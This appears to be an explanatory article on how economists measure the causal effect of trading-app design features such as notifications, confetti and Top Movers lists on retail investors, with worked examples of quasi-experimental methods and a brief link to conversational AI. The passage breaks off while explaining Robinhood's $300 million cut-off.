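# Causal evidence that persuasive interface design changes user decisions: trading apps and what they teach about conversational AI

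## Why is it hard to show that an app's design changed a decision?

A trading app lets people buy and sell shares, funds, options and cryptocurrencies on their phones without speaking to a broker. Most users are retail investors, meaning private individuals who trade with their own money. By late 2019, many online brokers in the United States had stopped charging commission on share trades, and some had borrowed features from games and social media, such as unsolicited messages, ranked lists of stocks, points and prizes, and animations that celebrate a purchase. Regulators call these features digital engagement practices. Economists have since tried to measure whether they change what people do with their money, and their methods are also useful outside finance. People now also consult conversational AI (chatbots and assistants that use a language model to answer in free text), and there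 too it is hard to tell a decision that the software changed from one the person would have made anyway.

### What the apps do, and why

Much of what outsiders know about these features comes from one legal case. On 16 December 2020 the Massachusetts Securities Division, the state's securities regulator, brought proceedings against Robinhood, a Californian broker that charges no commission, and the Division's *Administrative Complaint* describes the app in detail. The home screen showed new customers a list of stocks that were popular with other Robinhood customers. Thirty other lists included the 100 Most Popular and the Top Movers, the stocks whose prices had changed most. Customers received notifications about the daily change in value of the stocks they held. Those who had opened an account but not yet traded could receive one that included the words "Choosing stocks is hard" and linked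 to the Top Movers. Confetti fell down the screen after a trade. In October 2019 Robinhood opened a waiting list for a new cash account and let customers move up it by tapping a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day. Customers who stayed away moved down the list.

The Division also set out a motive. Robinhood earns money through payment for order flow: market makers, the trading firms that take the other side of customers' orders, pay the broker for sending those orders to them. More trades bring more revenue. Langvardt and Tierney (2022), in *On "Confetti Regulation"*, argue that this model gives developers every reason to maximise the time people spend in the app, and they compare such brokers with social networks that live on advertising and with slot machines. (They also reproduce the list of digital engagement practices on which the federal markets regulator, the Securities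 and Exchange Commission, asked for public comment in 2021. It runs from streaks and leaderboards to chatbots.)

In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing for investors, Robinhood says its transaction revenue depends on trading volumes and warns that its most active customers account for a disproportionately large share of that trading. By the figures in EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026), transactions brought in $867 million of the company's $1.424 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 61%.

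A broker may want its confetti to produce trades and not succeed, so evidence of motive doesn't establish an effect. The Division alleged that Robinhood's techniques had "resulted in" heavy trading by beginners, but its evidence was weaker than that claim. It reported that at least 670 customers with little or no investment experience averaged five or more trades a day, and that one complete beginner made 12,748 trades in a matter of months. But Massachusetts had 486,598 Robinhood accounts, so even if all 670 lived there, they were about one customer in 700. The Division offered no matching count for beginners at a broker without lists or confetti, some of whom presumably also trade heavily.

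Robinhood responded that it is a self-directed broker and makes no investment recommendations, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood accused of manipulating customers by Massachusetts regulator*. The Division had anticipated this defense and compared showing the lists to a broker handing a customer a list of stocks and then acting surprised when the customer buys from it.

The case ended in January 2024 without a ruling on whether the app's design had changed customers' decisions. Under the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), Robinhood paid a $7.5 million fine and neither admitted nor denied the allegations about the app. For its Massachusetts customers, it gave up the confetti, the tapping, the scratch-card style of free-stock reward and the general notifications that pointed to lists, most of which it had already dropped in 2021 and early 2022. The 2020 text described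 confetti after each trade, while the 2024 order described it after a customer's first trade. The heading "Robinhood Successfully Encouraged Inexperienced Investors to Execute Trades Frequently" became "Some inexperienced investors executed trades frequently". Parties negotiate such wording, so these changes are weak evidence, but the later heading is limited to what the trade counts could support.

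### Nine times as much trading, or less than twice

In the first quarter of 2020, Robinhood customers traded nine times as many shares per dollar in the average account as customers of its rival E-Trade, and 40 times as many as customers of Charles Schwab, according to a *New York Times* figure quoted in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Those multiples alone are not enough to show that the app's design caused the extra trading.

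Part of the gap arises because trading is measured per dollar in the account, and Robinhood accounts are small. The Massachusetts Securities Division put the median at about $240. If a student with $240 and a dentist with $24,000 each buy two shares in a month, the student trades a hundred times as much per dollar. Figures from Barber and colleagues allow a comparison per customer. In June 2020, Robinhood's 13 million users made 4.3 million trades a day, or 0.33 each, while E-Trade's 5.5 million customers made 1.1 million, or 0.20 each. By this measure, Robinhood's ratio to E-Trade is about 1.7 instead of nine, and its ratio to Schwab is 2.3 instead of 40. The comparison is rough because the dates do not quite match, brokers count trades differently, and a trade is not a share. Still, counting trades per customer removes most of the ninefold gap, even without considering design features such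 as confetti.

Selection may explain much of what remains. Selection means that groups differ because different people choose, or are chosen for, a treatment. *Fun and Games* (2022), a study by CFA Institute, the investment profession's main international body, includes a survey of more than 3,500 retail investors in 15 markets. Nearly 20% gave entertainment or speculation as their main reason for using a trading account. These people may well look for an app with confetti, but they would trade often without it. Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood's customers favor attention-grabbing stocks more than other retail investors do, which fits an app that attracts beginners. They also showed that the app's own features can explain part of the pattern.

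Platforms also choose which users see a design. According to the Division's 2024 account, Robinhood sent its "Choosing stocks is hard" message once, to certain customers who had just put money into an account. Many of them would have bought something that week without the message.

### The trade that would have happened anyway

The causal effect of a feature is the difference between what a person did with it and what the same person would have done without it. Statisticians write these outcomes as Y¹ and Y⁰, so the effect is Y¹ − Y⁰. Nobody can observe both for one person at one moment, so researchers compare averages between groups. This comparison is accurate only if the group without the feature behaves, on average, as the group with it would have behaved without it.

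Suppose an app has 1,000 users and sends a notification to the 200 who looked up a stock this week. Of those 200, 60 trade (30%). Of the other 800, 40 trade (5%). The gap is 25 percentage points. If someone could rerun the week without the notification and found that 52 of the 200 (26%) traded anyway, then the notification caused 4 points of the gap. The other 21 points come from selection, because the app notified people who were already more likely to trade.

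Plum could solve this by tossing a coin for each user and sending the message only on heads. Apart from the message, the two groups would then differ only by chance. Outside researchers can seldom get a broker to randomize in this way, so they look for a quasi-experiment, also called a natural experiment, in which the variation is as good as random but the researcher did not create it. A rule with a sharp cut-off, a launch date or a server failure may supply that variation. A study's identification strategy is its source of variation together with the assumptions that let researchers interpret a difference in behaviour as the effect of one cause.

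### The designs and what each one assumes

Even when a coin flip decides who is sent a message, some people won't see it. Suppose Plum sends a message to 500 randomly chosen users and nothing to another 500. Sixty users in the first group trade (12%), compared with 50 in the second (10%). The difference of 2 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of sending the message, whether or not users noticed it. This estimate assumes that the assignment was as good as random. A regulator deciding whether to ban the message would want this estimate.

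But perhaps only 200 of the 500 have notifications switched on. If the message had no effect on the other 300, the whole effect came from 40% of the group, and for them it was 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points. This is the complier effect, the effect on people whose exposure the assignment changed. The calculation also assumes that assignment works only through exposure. If Plum had also put a red badge on its icon for all 500, some users with silenced phones would have opened the app because of the badge, and 5 would be too high. The estimate doesn't show how the other 300 would react to messages if they saw them.

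Difference-in-differences can estimate a design's effect without random assignment. Suppose the trading app Plum launches a ranked list in March and its plainer rival, Oak, does not. Monthly trades per user rise from 4 to 7 at Plum and from 2 to 4 at Oak. Plum's rise of 3 overstates the list's effect if the whole market was getting busier, and the gap of 3 between the apps after the launch includes a gap of 2 that was already there. Subtracting Oak's rise of 2 from Plum's rise of 3 leaves an estimated effect of 1 trade per user per month.

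The design stands on parallel trends: without the list, Plum's average would have changed by as much as Oak's did. The formal statement in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) is

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰),

where the subscripts mark the periods before (0) and after (1), the superscript 0 means "without the treatment", A records which group a person belongs to, and E is an average. In words, the change that would have happened without the list is the same on average whichever group one looks at. The groups may start at different levels. People must also not react before the launch.

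That condition is stronger than it sounds, because it depends on how we measure the trend. Oak's users doubled their trading. If busy markets double everybody's trading, Plum would have gone from 4 to 8 without the list, and the true effect is minus 1. If trends are instead parallel in number of trades, we get the opposite answer from the same four numbers. This is why the checklist in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) includes a justification for the choice of functional form.

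Selection can still bias the estimate if people tend to join a new app in a month when they are already trading a lot. Suppose a man who normally trades four times a month joins Plum after a month of eight trades, then settles at five. The list has added one trade, but comparing his change with that of an Oak user who stays at four throughout gives an estimate of −3. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, derived the exact conditions under which the parallel trends assumption holds despite such selection. They found a trade-off between the assumptions a researcher makes about how people select themselves into treatment and those then needed about how untreated behaviour changes over time.

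An average can also mislead by hiding differences between users. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) gives the general warning that methods built on average effects can miss important details. For example, an average of one extra trade per user could mean that every user made one more trade or that one user in a hundred made a hundred more, and a regulator would care about the difference.

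An event study compares behavior shortly before and after a dated event. For example, Plum notifies 10,000 users about a stock at ten o'clock. In each of the three hours before, they made about 20 trades in it. In the next hour they make 45, then 24, then 20 again, so the notification seems to have produced 29 extra trades. This estimate is right only if nothing else affected trading at ten o'clock. Often something else did, because the platform sends the notification just after the price jumps, and users also hear the news behind the jump from other sources.

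The windows before the event also serve as a check, because a drift in those hours would indicate a problem. When the data are few and noisy, finding no drift is weaker evidence than it seems. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* recommends reporting how large a divergence the check could have detected and how well the conclusion would hold up if trends had diverged.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a fixed cut-off that decides who is treated. Suppose Plum notifies users whenever a stock moves by 5% or more in a day. Among stocks that moved 4.9%, 30 in every 10,000 users trade, compared with 42 among stocks that moved 5.1%. The stocks are otherwise much alike, so the notification accounts for the extra 12 users. Comparing 2% moves with 9% moves would mix the effect of the notification with the effect of a larger price move. The method assumes that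 everything else that affects trading changes smoothly across the cut-off. This fails if a popular news site also features stocks from 5% upwards, or if someone can deliberately push a case over the cut-off. Even when the assumption holds, the result applies near 5% and may not apply to a crash of 30%. Barber and colleagues used a real cut-off of this kind, since Robinhood's Top Movers list included only companies worth more than $300 million.

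An outage design compares behaviour while a service is down with behaviour at matched times when it works. Suppose a broker called Plum goes down from ten to eleven on a Tuesday. Across all brokers, retail investors make 800 trades in the most talked-about stocks during that hour, compared with 1,000 in the same hour on other Tuesdays. Trades in obscure stocks fall only from 200 to 190. Plum's customers therefore appear to account for a larger share of trading in talked-about stocks than in obscure ones. This comparison is valid only if the timing of the outage is unrelated to what customers would have done in that hour.

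Trading apps tend to fail when demand is high. Robinhood's platform went down at the opening bell on Monday 2 March 2020 and stayed down all day, while the Dow Jones index made what was then its largest one-day point gain. The company lists surges in trading volume among the causes of slowdowns and failures, so an ordinary Monday is a poor comparison for that day. An outage also removes the whole app at once, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of the lists from that of the confetti or of simply being able to trade from anywhere.

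A placebo test repeats an analysis where no effect should exist, to check whether the method finds false effects. For example, the 5% comparison can be repeated at 3%, where Plum sends nothing. If trading rises only from 18 to 19 per 10,000 users across that line, the test reveals no problem. If it jumps by 12, the method is producing false effects. But the test only catches problems that affect both comparisons. The news site that features stocks from 5% upwards would distort the comparison at 5% but not the one at 3%, so the test would miss it.

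### Activity, choice and outcome

Studies of trading apps measure three things. Activity is whether and how often someone trades, choice is what they pick, and outcome is whether they end up better off. Researchers often measure outcome by the abnormal return, which is an investment's return minus that of a benchmark.

An app's design can easily change how often people trade without changing what they choose to buy, or the reverse. Suppose a woman who buys one index fund on the first of every month sees a ranked list and buys a fashionable stock instead. She still makes one trade, so a study of trading activity would find no effect, even though the list changed her choice. Confetti might lead her brother to buy his usual fund in four small purchases instead of one, which quadruples his activity but barely changes his choice or his wealth.

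People often infer that an app's design harms investors because it makes them trade more, without measuring their gains and losses. Langvardt and Tierney cite decades of research in which retail investors, as a group, do worse the more actively they trade. That is good reason for worry, but much of the research compares people who like to trade with people who do not, so it has the same selection problem as the nine-times figure. Some users may even benefit from trading more. CFA Institute argues that game-like features bring in younger people, who are at an age when they can and should take investment risk. Someone whose savings would otherwise have sat in a current account could gain from making a first purchase after a cheerful notification. To find out, a study has to measure users' gains and losses, which takes far more data than counting trades because stock prices swing by much more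 in a month than one notification is likely to add or subtract.

The distinction between whether people buy and which product they buy matters more with chatbots. Someone who asks an assistant which of two funds to buy has usually already decided to buy one, so a study that only counted purchases would find no effect, even if the answer strongly influenced which fund they chose.

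## Do notifications make investors trade more or take more risk?

Notifications are the easiest digital engagement practice to study, because a platform logs when it sent each one and to whom. Their effect is harder to separate from the effects of the news behind them and of how the platform chose the recipients. Economists have found three ways to do this. One broker notified only some of its customers about each event, Robinhood notifies by a fixed rule, and on a third platform technical faults stop some notifications from arriving. Activity rose after the notification in all three settings. Evidence that people also took more risk on each trade comes only from the first broker, where the increase was small.

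### A broker that notified some customers and not others

Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking*, studied a discount broker with a UK licence that sold contracts for difference, in which the customer and the broker settle the change in a stock's price without either having to buy the stock. The customer chooses the leverage for each trade, up to ten times the stake. With a $100 stake and leverage of six, a customer has $600 of exposure to the stock and loses $30 if it falls 5%. Leverage is a useful measure of risk-taking because customers set it separately from their choice of stock.

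On 27 February 2017 the broker began sending notifications such as "$HRI shares up over 5.0%". It sent them after one-day price moves of at least 3%, after multi-day runs totaling at least 15%, and before companies' earnings reports. By the end of March 2018 it had sent more than 20 million notifications covering 9,969 events. On average, about 2,200 of the 243,617 customers in the data were notified of each event. The study compares them with the other customers, who could trade the same stock at the same time but received no notification.

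Arnold and colleagues define an "attention trade" as a customer's trade in the stock named in a notification within 24 hours of that notification. They chose that window because recipients' trading in the stock spiked in the first eight hours and had faded after about a day. Half of the attention trades came within 1.35 hours.

The study used only the first notification each customer received about each stock, so the broker could not yet have learned how that customer reacts to notifications about that stock. It compared the leverage of each recipient's last trade in any stock during the week before the notification with that of their first trade in the named stock during the 24 hours after. It then subtracted the corresponding change among customers who received no notification. Leverage rose by 0.1865 more among recipients, which the paper reports as 19 percentage points. For every $100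 staked, recipients' exposure to the stock rose by about $19 more.

The increase in leverage is small, about 3% of the 6.07 average for trades that did not follow a notification. If the stock falls 5%, a customer with $100 staked loses $31.28 instead of $30.35. Arnold and colleagues call the effect remarkable and report that it equals 12.5% of the usual variation in one person's leverage. It was larger for men (20 points) than for women (7 points, which chance could explain), and larger for people under 35 than for people over 55. After a notification, customers with a loss in the stock raised their leverage by 15 points, and customers with a gain raised theirs by only 2.

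The notifications affected the number of trades more than they affected leverage. In the day after a notification, recipients made about 14 more trades in the named stock per 1,000 notifications, and no more trades than usual in other stocks. About two thirds of the extra trades were sales or bets on a fall. Percentage increases are harder to interpret than the count of extra trades, because hardly anyone trades a given stock on a given day. The revised paper's figures imply a 31-fold rise in purchases and a 64-fold rise in sales over the average day. *Paying Attention* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2019), an earlier draft on the same broker, reported rises of 102% and 132%, evidently from different baselines. Since each extra trade carried leverage of about six, the extra trades probably added more risk than the 3% increase in leverage did.

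### Did the broker pick people who were about to take risks?

The broker chose who received notifications, and nobody outside the company knows how. Recipients already used more leverage, averaging 6.27 against 5.6 for non-recipients. A difference-in-differences analysis removes a constant gap like this, but its estimate would be too high if the broker tended to notify people who were about to raise their leverage anyway.

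Arnold and colleagues addressed this with a triple difference, which uses the trades that recipients made in stocks the notification did not mention. If the broker had simply found people in an increasingly daring mood, their leverage would have gone up in those stocks too. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives these changes in the amount riding on a stock per $100 staked:

| | Stock named in the notification | Other stocks |
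|---|---|---|
| Recipients | +$17.24 | +$14.39 |
| Non-recipients | −$3.42 | +$3.45 |
| Difference | $20.66 | $10.94 |

The triple difference is $20.66 − $10.94 = $9.72, or about 10 percentage points, which is half the original estimate. If the broker sent notifications to people who were already becoming bolder, 10 points is the better estimate. If the notification made people bolder in everything they traded that day, the subtraction removes part of the real effect, which is then closer to 19 points. Either way, the increase is between about 1.6% and 3% of normal leverage.

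A triple difference can't rule out that the broker predicted which customers were about to make a risky trade in which stocks. The broker could see which stock pages each customer had opened and which stocks they had traded, so Arnold and colleagues repeated the analysis on customers who lacked one or the other kind of history. The increase was still 19 points among customers who had not opened the stock's page in the previous week. It was 14 points among those who had never traded the stock, compared with 10 among those who had. So the result does not depend on the broker using a customer's own history with a stock. It could still depend on a recommendation system that predicts what a customer will do from the behaviour of similar customers.

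They also ran placebo tests and found no effect from notifications dated one, two or three days too early, or from 10,000 invented at random. Another check compared recipients' trades after a notification with the same people's trades in the same stocks after similar price moves before February 2017, when the broker sent no notifications. Leverage was 1.01 higher after notifications, more than five times the main estimate. If the main estimate is right, most of that gap must have some other cause, such as a general drift towards higher leverage at the broker, so this check adds little.

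The leverage comparison also covers only people who traded, a weakness that more data of the same kind would not fix. Suppose a woman uses leverage of five for planned trades and seven for impulsive ones. If a notification adds one impulsive trade to her week, her average leverage rises even though she uses the same leverage on the trades she would have made anyway. The notification has made her take more risk, but only by adding a trade. The study cannot distinguish this effect from that of a notification that leads people to use more leverage on trades they were already going to make.

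### Robinhood's 5% rule

Robinhood notifies customers when a stock they hold or have put on a watch list moves 5% from the previous day's closing price, unless they have switched the feature off. The app doesn't choose recipients individually, which removes most of the concern about who receives a notification. Timing is still a concern because the notification arrives during a large price move.

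Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, collected 279,150 cases from 2017 to 2020 in which a stock crossed the 5% threshold during the trading day, and counted retail trades in fifteen-minute windows before and after. Moss had no access to customers' accounts, so the counts cover retail trades at all brokers. These trades are identifiable in public records because the firms that fill retail orders usually improve on the quoted price by a fraction of a cent.

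The raw counts don't isolate the notification's effect, because retail trading began to climb about an hour before the stock crossed the notification threshold. Whatever was moving the price was also attracting traders. To correct for this, Moss compared retail trading with trading by everyone else, chiefly institutions, which react to the same news but are unlikely to act on a Robinhood notification. For example, if retail trades rise from 20 to 24 per window just before the threshold while other trades rise from 200 to 240, retail trades are rising by one for every ten others. If other trades then reach 260, news alone would have raised retail trades to 26. If the actual count is 34, the notification accounts for the other 8.

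After this correction, retail trades rose by about 25% in the fifteen minutes after the notification. That was about eight extra trades on a base of 29 when the stock had gone up, and about six extra when it had gone down. Trading returned to its earlier level within about an hour. Moss estimates that 1% of the Robinhood customers who held the stock traded in that hour. The UK-licensed broker's figure is similar: 1.39% of notifications were followed by a trade in the named stock within a day, even though few of those recipients owned it. Mambrini (2025) reports that notifications raised trading volume by 11% in an online experiment with over 9,000 consumers, which is described in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Digital engagement practices*.

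The 25% increase understates the change among Robinhood's own customers, because the base also includes trades by customers of every other broker. For example, if Robinhood users had made a third of the 29 trades before the notification, eight extra trades would increase their trading by more than 80%.

The correction assumes that, without a notification, retail investors would have followed the institutions' pattern, but they might not have. Someone with a day job may hear the news twenty minutes after a trading desk does, and the method would attribute that person's trade to the notification. Moss ran two placebo tests of this assumption. At a 4% threshold, where Robinhood sends no notification, the jump in retail trading was about 85% smaller, though still statistically significant. But Moss used only stocks that reached 4% and never reached 5% that day. Retail interest in these stalled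 moves might have faded anyway, so the smaller jump is weaker evidence than it seems.

The other placebo test used Robinhood's outages. When a stock's price change crossed 5% while customers could not trade on Robinhood, retail trading did not jump. This is good evidence that the extra trades came from Robinhood's customers and not from people at other brokers who had set their own price alarms at a round number. It is weaker evidence that the notification caused the trades, since an outage also stops customers who were watching the price on their own from trading.

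After a rise, sales made up 75% of the extra trades, and after a fall, purchases made up 83%. However, Moss's draft describes the method for telling purchases from sales the wrong way round. A customer who sells at a quoted $45.00 and gets a slightly better price receives $45.001, so a price just above a whole cent indicates a sale, but the draft classes it as a purchase. If the calculations contained the same mistake, the finding would reverse. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, because two other studies agree with the reported direction. In *Fast-Thinking Attention and the Disposition Effect*, Glaze (2022) labels such a trade as a sale and also finds more selling after rises. In *Examining High-Frequency Patterns in Robinhood Users' Trading Behavior*, Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu (2025) found that Robinhood users buy more strongly after extreme falls than after extreme rises.

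Moss's curriculum vitae from December 2024 lists no published version of the notification study (Moss, 2024). A successor paper on how charts affect investors was under revision at the *Journal of Accounting Research*. The 25% figure therefore comes from a January 2022 draft.

### What customers saw when they opened the app

Moss also used the notifications to study whether a display in the app affects trading. A notification brings a burst of Robinhood customers into the market. If something that only Robinhood shows starts to affect retail trading at that moment, how the app displays it is a likely reason.

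Robinhood charts a company's actual and expected earnings per share over the last four quarters as dots, and the vertical axis stretches to fit those eight numbers. If analysts expected $1.00 and the company earned $1.05, the surprise fills half the height of the chart when the other dots lie between $0.95 and $1.05, but is barely visible when they range from zero to $2.00. Accounting researchers usually divide the surprise by the stock's price instead, which has nothing to do with how the chart looks.

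Retail trading after notifications tracked how big the earnings surprise looked on the app's chart, but not the accounting measure of the surprise. A surprise that looked one standard deviation bigger reduced customers' net selling by about 6% when the stock had risen, and reduced their net buying by 8% when it had fallen. Moss found these effects similar in size to that of the past year's return, which the app also showed. The link was absent before Robinhood introduced the chart in January 2017 and during outages.

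These are small changes to a small burst of trading, and the before-and-after comparison covers a single month. The second result is also odd, because customers bought less of a fallen stock when its recent profits looked better. It is hard to describe that as people learning something useful from the chart. But the main point holds up: two companies with the same surprise drew different trades because an axis had a different scale. (As for whether the notified trades were wiser, Moss found that they predicted the following week's returns about as well as earlier ones did.)

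### Selling winners

Glaze's doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado used the same 5% rule to test whether notifications worsen the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Selling a winner can be sensible, but doing so habitually tends to raise the investor's tax bill and gives up later gains if rising stocks keep rising.

Glaze measured how much retail investors' sales of a stock changed from the hour before it crossed the 5% threshold to the hour after, in 169,161 cases between May 2018 and August 2020. All the stocks had crossed the threshold, but those with many Robinhood owners triggered more notifications than those with few. Glaze reweighted the stocks with few Robinhood owners to match the others on past retail trading, company size and the ratio of book value to market value.

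For stocks whose owners included few Robinhood users, sales rose 32 percentage points more after a 5% gain than after a 5% loss. For stocks with many Robinhood users, the gap was 11 points wider. By the second hour, this extra gap had shrunk to about 6 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of retail investors' tendency to sell the day's winners therefore existed without the notifications, which may have strengthened it for an hour.

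The word "may" is needed because the 11 points are significant only at the 10% level in this strictest version of the test. The outage placebo is too noisy to settle the matter. It had just 1,161 cases, and its estimate of the extra gap was about 20 points, larger than the main result, but the true figure could be zero or 50. Economists normally measure the disposition effect from the price a person paid, but Glaze measured it from the previous day's close, so someone who bought at $40 and sold when the price went from $20 to $21 counts as selling a winner.

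### Notifications that never arrived

Chen's *Push to Read and Trade* comes closest to random assignment. The platform in this study uses a recommendation system to match news to investors, so people who get a notification about a stock tend to be following it already. But about 7% of notifications fail to reach the phone because of problems on the platform's side, such as network congestion. Chen compared people who received a notification with people who were sent one about the same news but never received it. The system had selected both groups, and both could still find the story by opening the app.

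A 7% failure rate across 4,187,269 observations would leave roughly 290,000 cases for comparison, enough to detect very small differences. Investors whose notification arrived clicked on the stock about 3% more in the first hour than those whose notification failed. There was no detectable difference overall in the next 23 hours. The 3% is an intention-to-treat effect, which includes investors who never looked at the notification, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

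The first-hour response was much stronger for stocks that people already owned or followed. Chen's coefficients imply about 12% more clicks for stocks on the investor's watch list and almost 50% more for stocks in the portfolio. In both cases some difference persisted into the following day. However, in the 24 hours before the notification, when delivery could not have mattered, people whose notification would later arrive had already clicked about 6% more on watch-list stocks. That gap is at least as large as the one in the 23 hours from the second hour onwards, so the notification may have had no lasting effect for those stocks. It also suggests that delivery failures are not quite random, perhaps because a phone in use is easier to reach. The same check found no earlier difference for stocks outside the watch list, which makes the 3% more trustworthy than the larger figures.

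Chen calls the results, which appeared on a conference poster, preliminary. They cover clicks and reading, not purchases, sales or risk. Clicking commits no money, so a 3% rise in clicks could mean a far smaller rise in trades. A 2025 version of the poster refers readers to a separate paper, *Queue to Read and Trade*, for the mechanism.

Notifications can also reduce activity. *Not So Timely* (2025) used data from a large notification platform in China, where the common practice is to send a notification the moment a user turns on the phone's screen. A regression discontinuity at the edge of the system's "listening windows" showed that these screen-on notifications reduced daily use of the app. In a second quasi-experiment, the delay varied more or less by accident, because a phone's screen-on signal sometimes came moments before an app asked to send its notification. Notifications that arrived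 one or two minutes after the screen came on led to more use than instant ones. People who have just picked up their phone usually have something else in mind, and the study suggests that an interruption at that moment annoys them. The study covered apps in general, not trading apps, and measured use, not money. Still, a broker that copied the practice might reduce its customers' trading.

### Attention or information?

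A notification can affect trading in at least two ways, by bringing a stock to mind and by telling the recipient something, usually that the price has moved. Moss separates the two by imagining a notification that shows only the stock's name. Its effect would come from attention, and any additional effect of the real notification would come from information. The difference matters to regulators because the effect on trading is hard to defend as a service if notifications work mainly by interrupting people, but if they work by telling people about events they would want to know of, sending fewer would leave customers less informed.

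Arnold and colleagues argue that the notifications increased leverage by drawing investors' attention rather than by giving them new information. The notifications contained only public facts, and leverage rose by similar amounts after good and bad news. Recipients who opened the stock's information page before trading increased their leverage no more than those who didn't. The effect also remained when notifications that coincided with company news were excluded. These results are consistent with people reacting to the interruption, but a public fact may still be new to the recipient. Someone who wasn't watching a stock learns from the notification that it has fallen 5%, and may sensibly want to act on that.

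Moss argues that the notifications worked by informing customers, not just by reminding them of a stock. A bare reminder gives someone who owns a stock no reason to prefer buying more to selling, yet the notified customers mostly sold after rises and bought after falls, so they must have been responding to the notification's content. This seems partly right, but Robinhood customers may trade this way after any sharp move, notified or not. Ardia and colleagues found that the tilt towards buying after falls is strongest immediately after the move and then fades, which is also what one would expect from a notification. So the direction of the trades shows that customers knew which way the price had gone, but they could have learned it from the notification or from the first screen they saw after opening the app.

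Much of the disagreement probably comes from who received the notifications. At the contracts-for-difference broker, only 2.8% of notifications went to people who held the stock, and 87% of first notifications went to people who had never traded it or looked at its page. These people mainly learned that the company existed and that its price was moving. At Robinhood, the recipients had bought the stock or chosen to follow it, so they already had a reason to care about its price. Chen found a much larger response for stocks in people's own portfolios, which fits this explanation but would also fit people paying more attention to anything that concerns their own money.

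Chen adds a third factor, information about other people. Someone who gets a notification can infer that many others have probably just received the same news. Some recipients will hurry to trade first, and some won't trade because they think the price already reflects the news. This effect could cancel out part of the response to the news, and a study that measured only total clicks or trades would miss it.

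None of the four trading studies included a notification that only named a stock. The closest were the contracts-for-difference broker's notices of upcoming earnings reports, which gave a date but no price. A broker could randomly split its customers into three equal groups and send one group only the stock's name, another the name and the price move, and the third nothing. Comparing the name-only group with the group that got nothing would measure the effect of drawing attention to the stock, and comparing the two notified groups would measure the added effect of reporting the price move.

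## Do rankings and displays change what people buy and sell?

A notification can reach people who weren't thinking of trading, but a ranked list reaches only those who open the app. Many of them have already decided to buy something, so the list's most likely effect is on what they buy. Lists are also convenient to study because they have a cutoff. In a top-ten list, the tenth and eleventh funds may be almost identical, but only the tenth is shown. Economists who compared investments just above and below the cutoff found that being listed attracts buyers, although they disagree widely about how many. Other studies found that displaying already available facts more prominently changed which investments people sold.

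### Robinhood's Top Movers

Robinhood's Top Movers list showed the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most since the previous day's close, with gainers and losers mixed together. Newspapers and financial websites mostly list the two separately and display gainers more prominently, and people search Google for "top gainers today" more than twice as often as for "top losers today". Barber and colleagues reasoned that if the list influences what Robinhood's customers buy, those customers should buy big losers about as readily as big gainers, while retail investors in general should prefer gainers.

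Until August 2020 Robinhood published the number of customers who held each stock, and a website called Robintrack recorded the figures about once an hour. The rise in that number during the trading day served as the measure of buying on Robinhood. For retail investors in general, Barber and colleagues took purchases minus sales from public trade records. They ranked each day's 20 biggest movers by the overnight change in price, so that the ranking came before the trading they wanted to explain. These are the estimates from their July 2021 draft:

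| | Robinhood customers (new holders) | All retail investors (purchases minus sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Each place higher in the ranking | +7.20 | +13.41 |
| Price fell instead of rising | +46.49 | −133.2 |
| Further change per place if the price fell | +3.46 | −6.59 |
| Day's biggest mover, faller compared with riser | +116 | −265 |

The last row combines the two above it. The biggest mover scores 20 points and the twentieth scores 1, so for a top-ranked stock on Robinhood the difference is 46.49 + 20 × 3.46, or about 116 more new holders if it had plunged than if it had soared. Retail investors in general strongly favored the stock that had soared. One column counts holders and the other counts trades, so only the directions are comparable.

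Robinhood customers' preference for falling stocks disappeared when the ranking used the whole day's price change. The biggest faller then gained about 26 fewer new holders than the biggest riser, while retail investors in general still strongly preferred risers. With either ranking, Robinhood customers made little distinction between risers and fallers.

A list that shows falls as prominently as rises would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Robinhood may have attracted more bargain hunters, as Barber and colleagues acknowledge. Its notifications could also contribute, because the 5% rule covers falls as well as rises, and a customer may buy a watch-list stock after learning that it has dropped.

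The concentration of Robinhood's trading doesn't settle the matter either. The ten most-bought stocks each day made up 35% of its customers' net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors in general, as one might expect from an app that shows everybody the same short list. But the ten most-sold stocks made up 25% of net selling on Robinhood and 14% elsewhere, which is also an 11-point gap, and a list of stocks to look at gives nobody a particular reason to sell. Customers who buy a stock together may later sell it together, but a difference in the kind of customer would explain both gaps more simply.

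### The $300 million line

Robinhood's rule that a company had to be worth more than $300 million to appear among the Top Movers gave Barber and colleagues a way round these objections. Bargain hunters have little reason to treat a company worth $299 million differently from one worth $301 million, and the 5% notifications went out for both. Only the larger company could be on the list. The regression discontinuity equation is

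ΔU = b₀ + b₁A + Σ b₂ₙ(M − 300)ⁿ + Σ b₃ₙ(M − 300)ⁿA + e, with each sum running from n = 1 to N.

ΔU is the number of holders a stock gained during the day. M is the company's market value at the opening, in millions of dollars. A is 1 if M is above 300 and 0 otherwise, and e stands for everything else that affects buying. With N = 1, the equation fits one straight line to the stocks below $300 million and another to those above, with slopes that may differ. With N = 2 or 3, it fits curves. Every term in brackets is zero at exactly $300 million, so b₁ is the jump at that point from the line for smaller companies to the line for larger ones. If the first line reaches 60 new holders at the cut-off and the second starts at 150, b₁ is 90.

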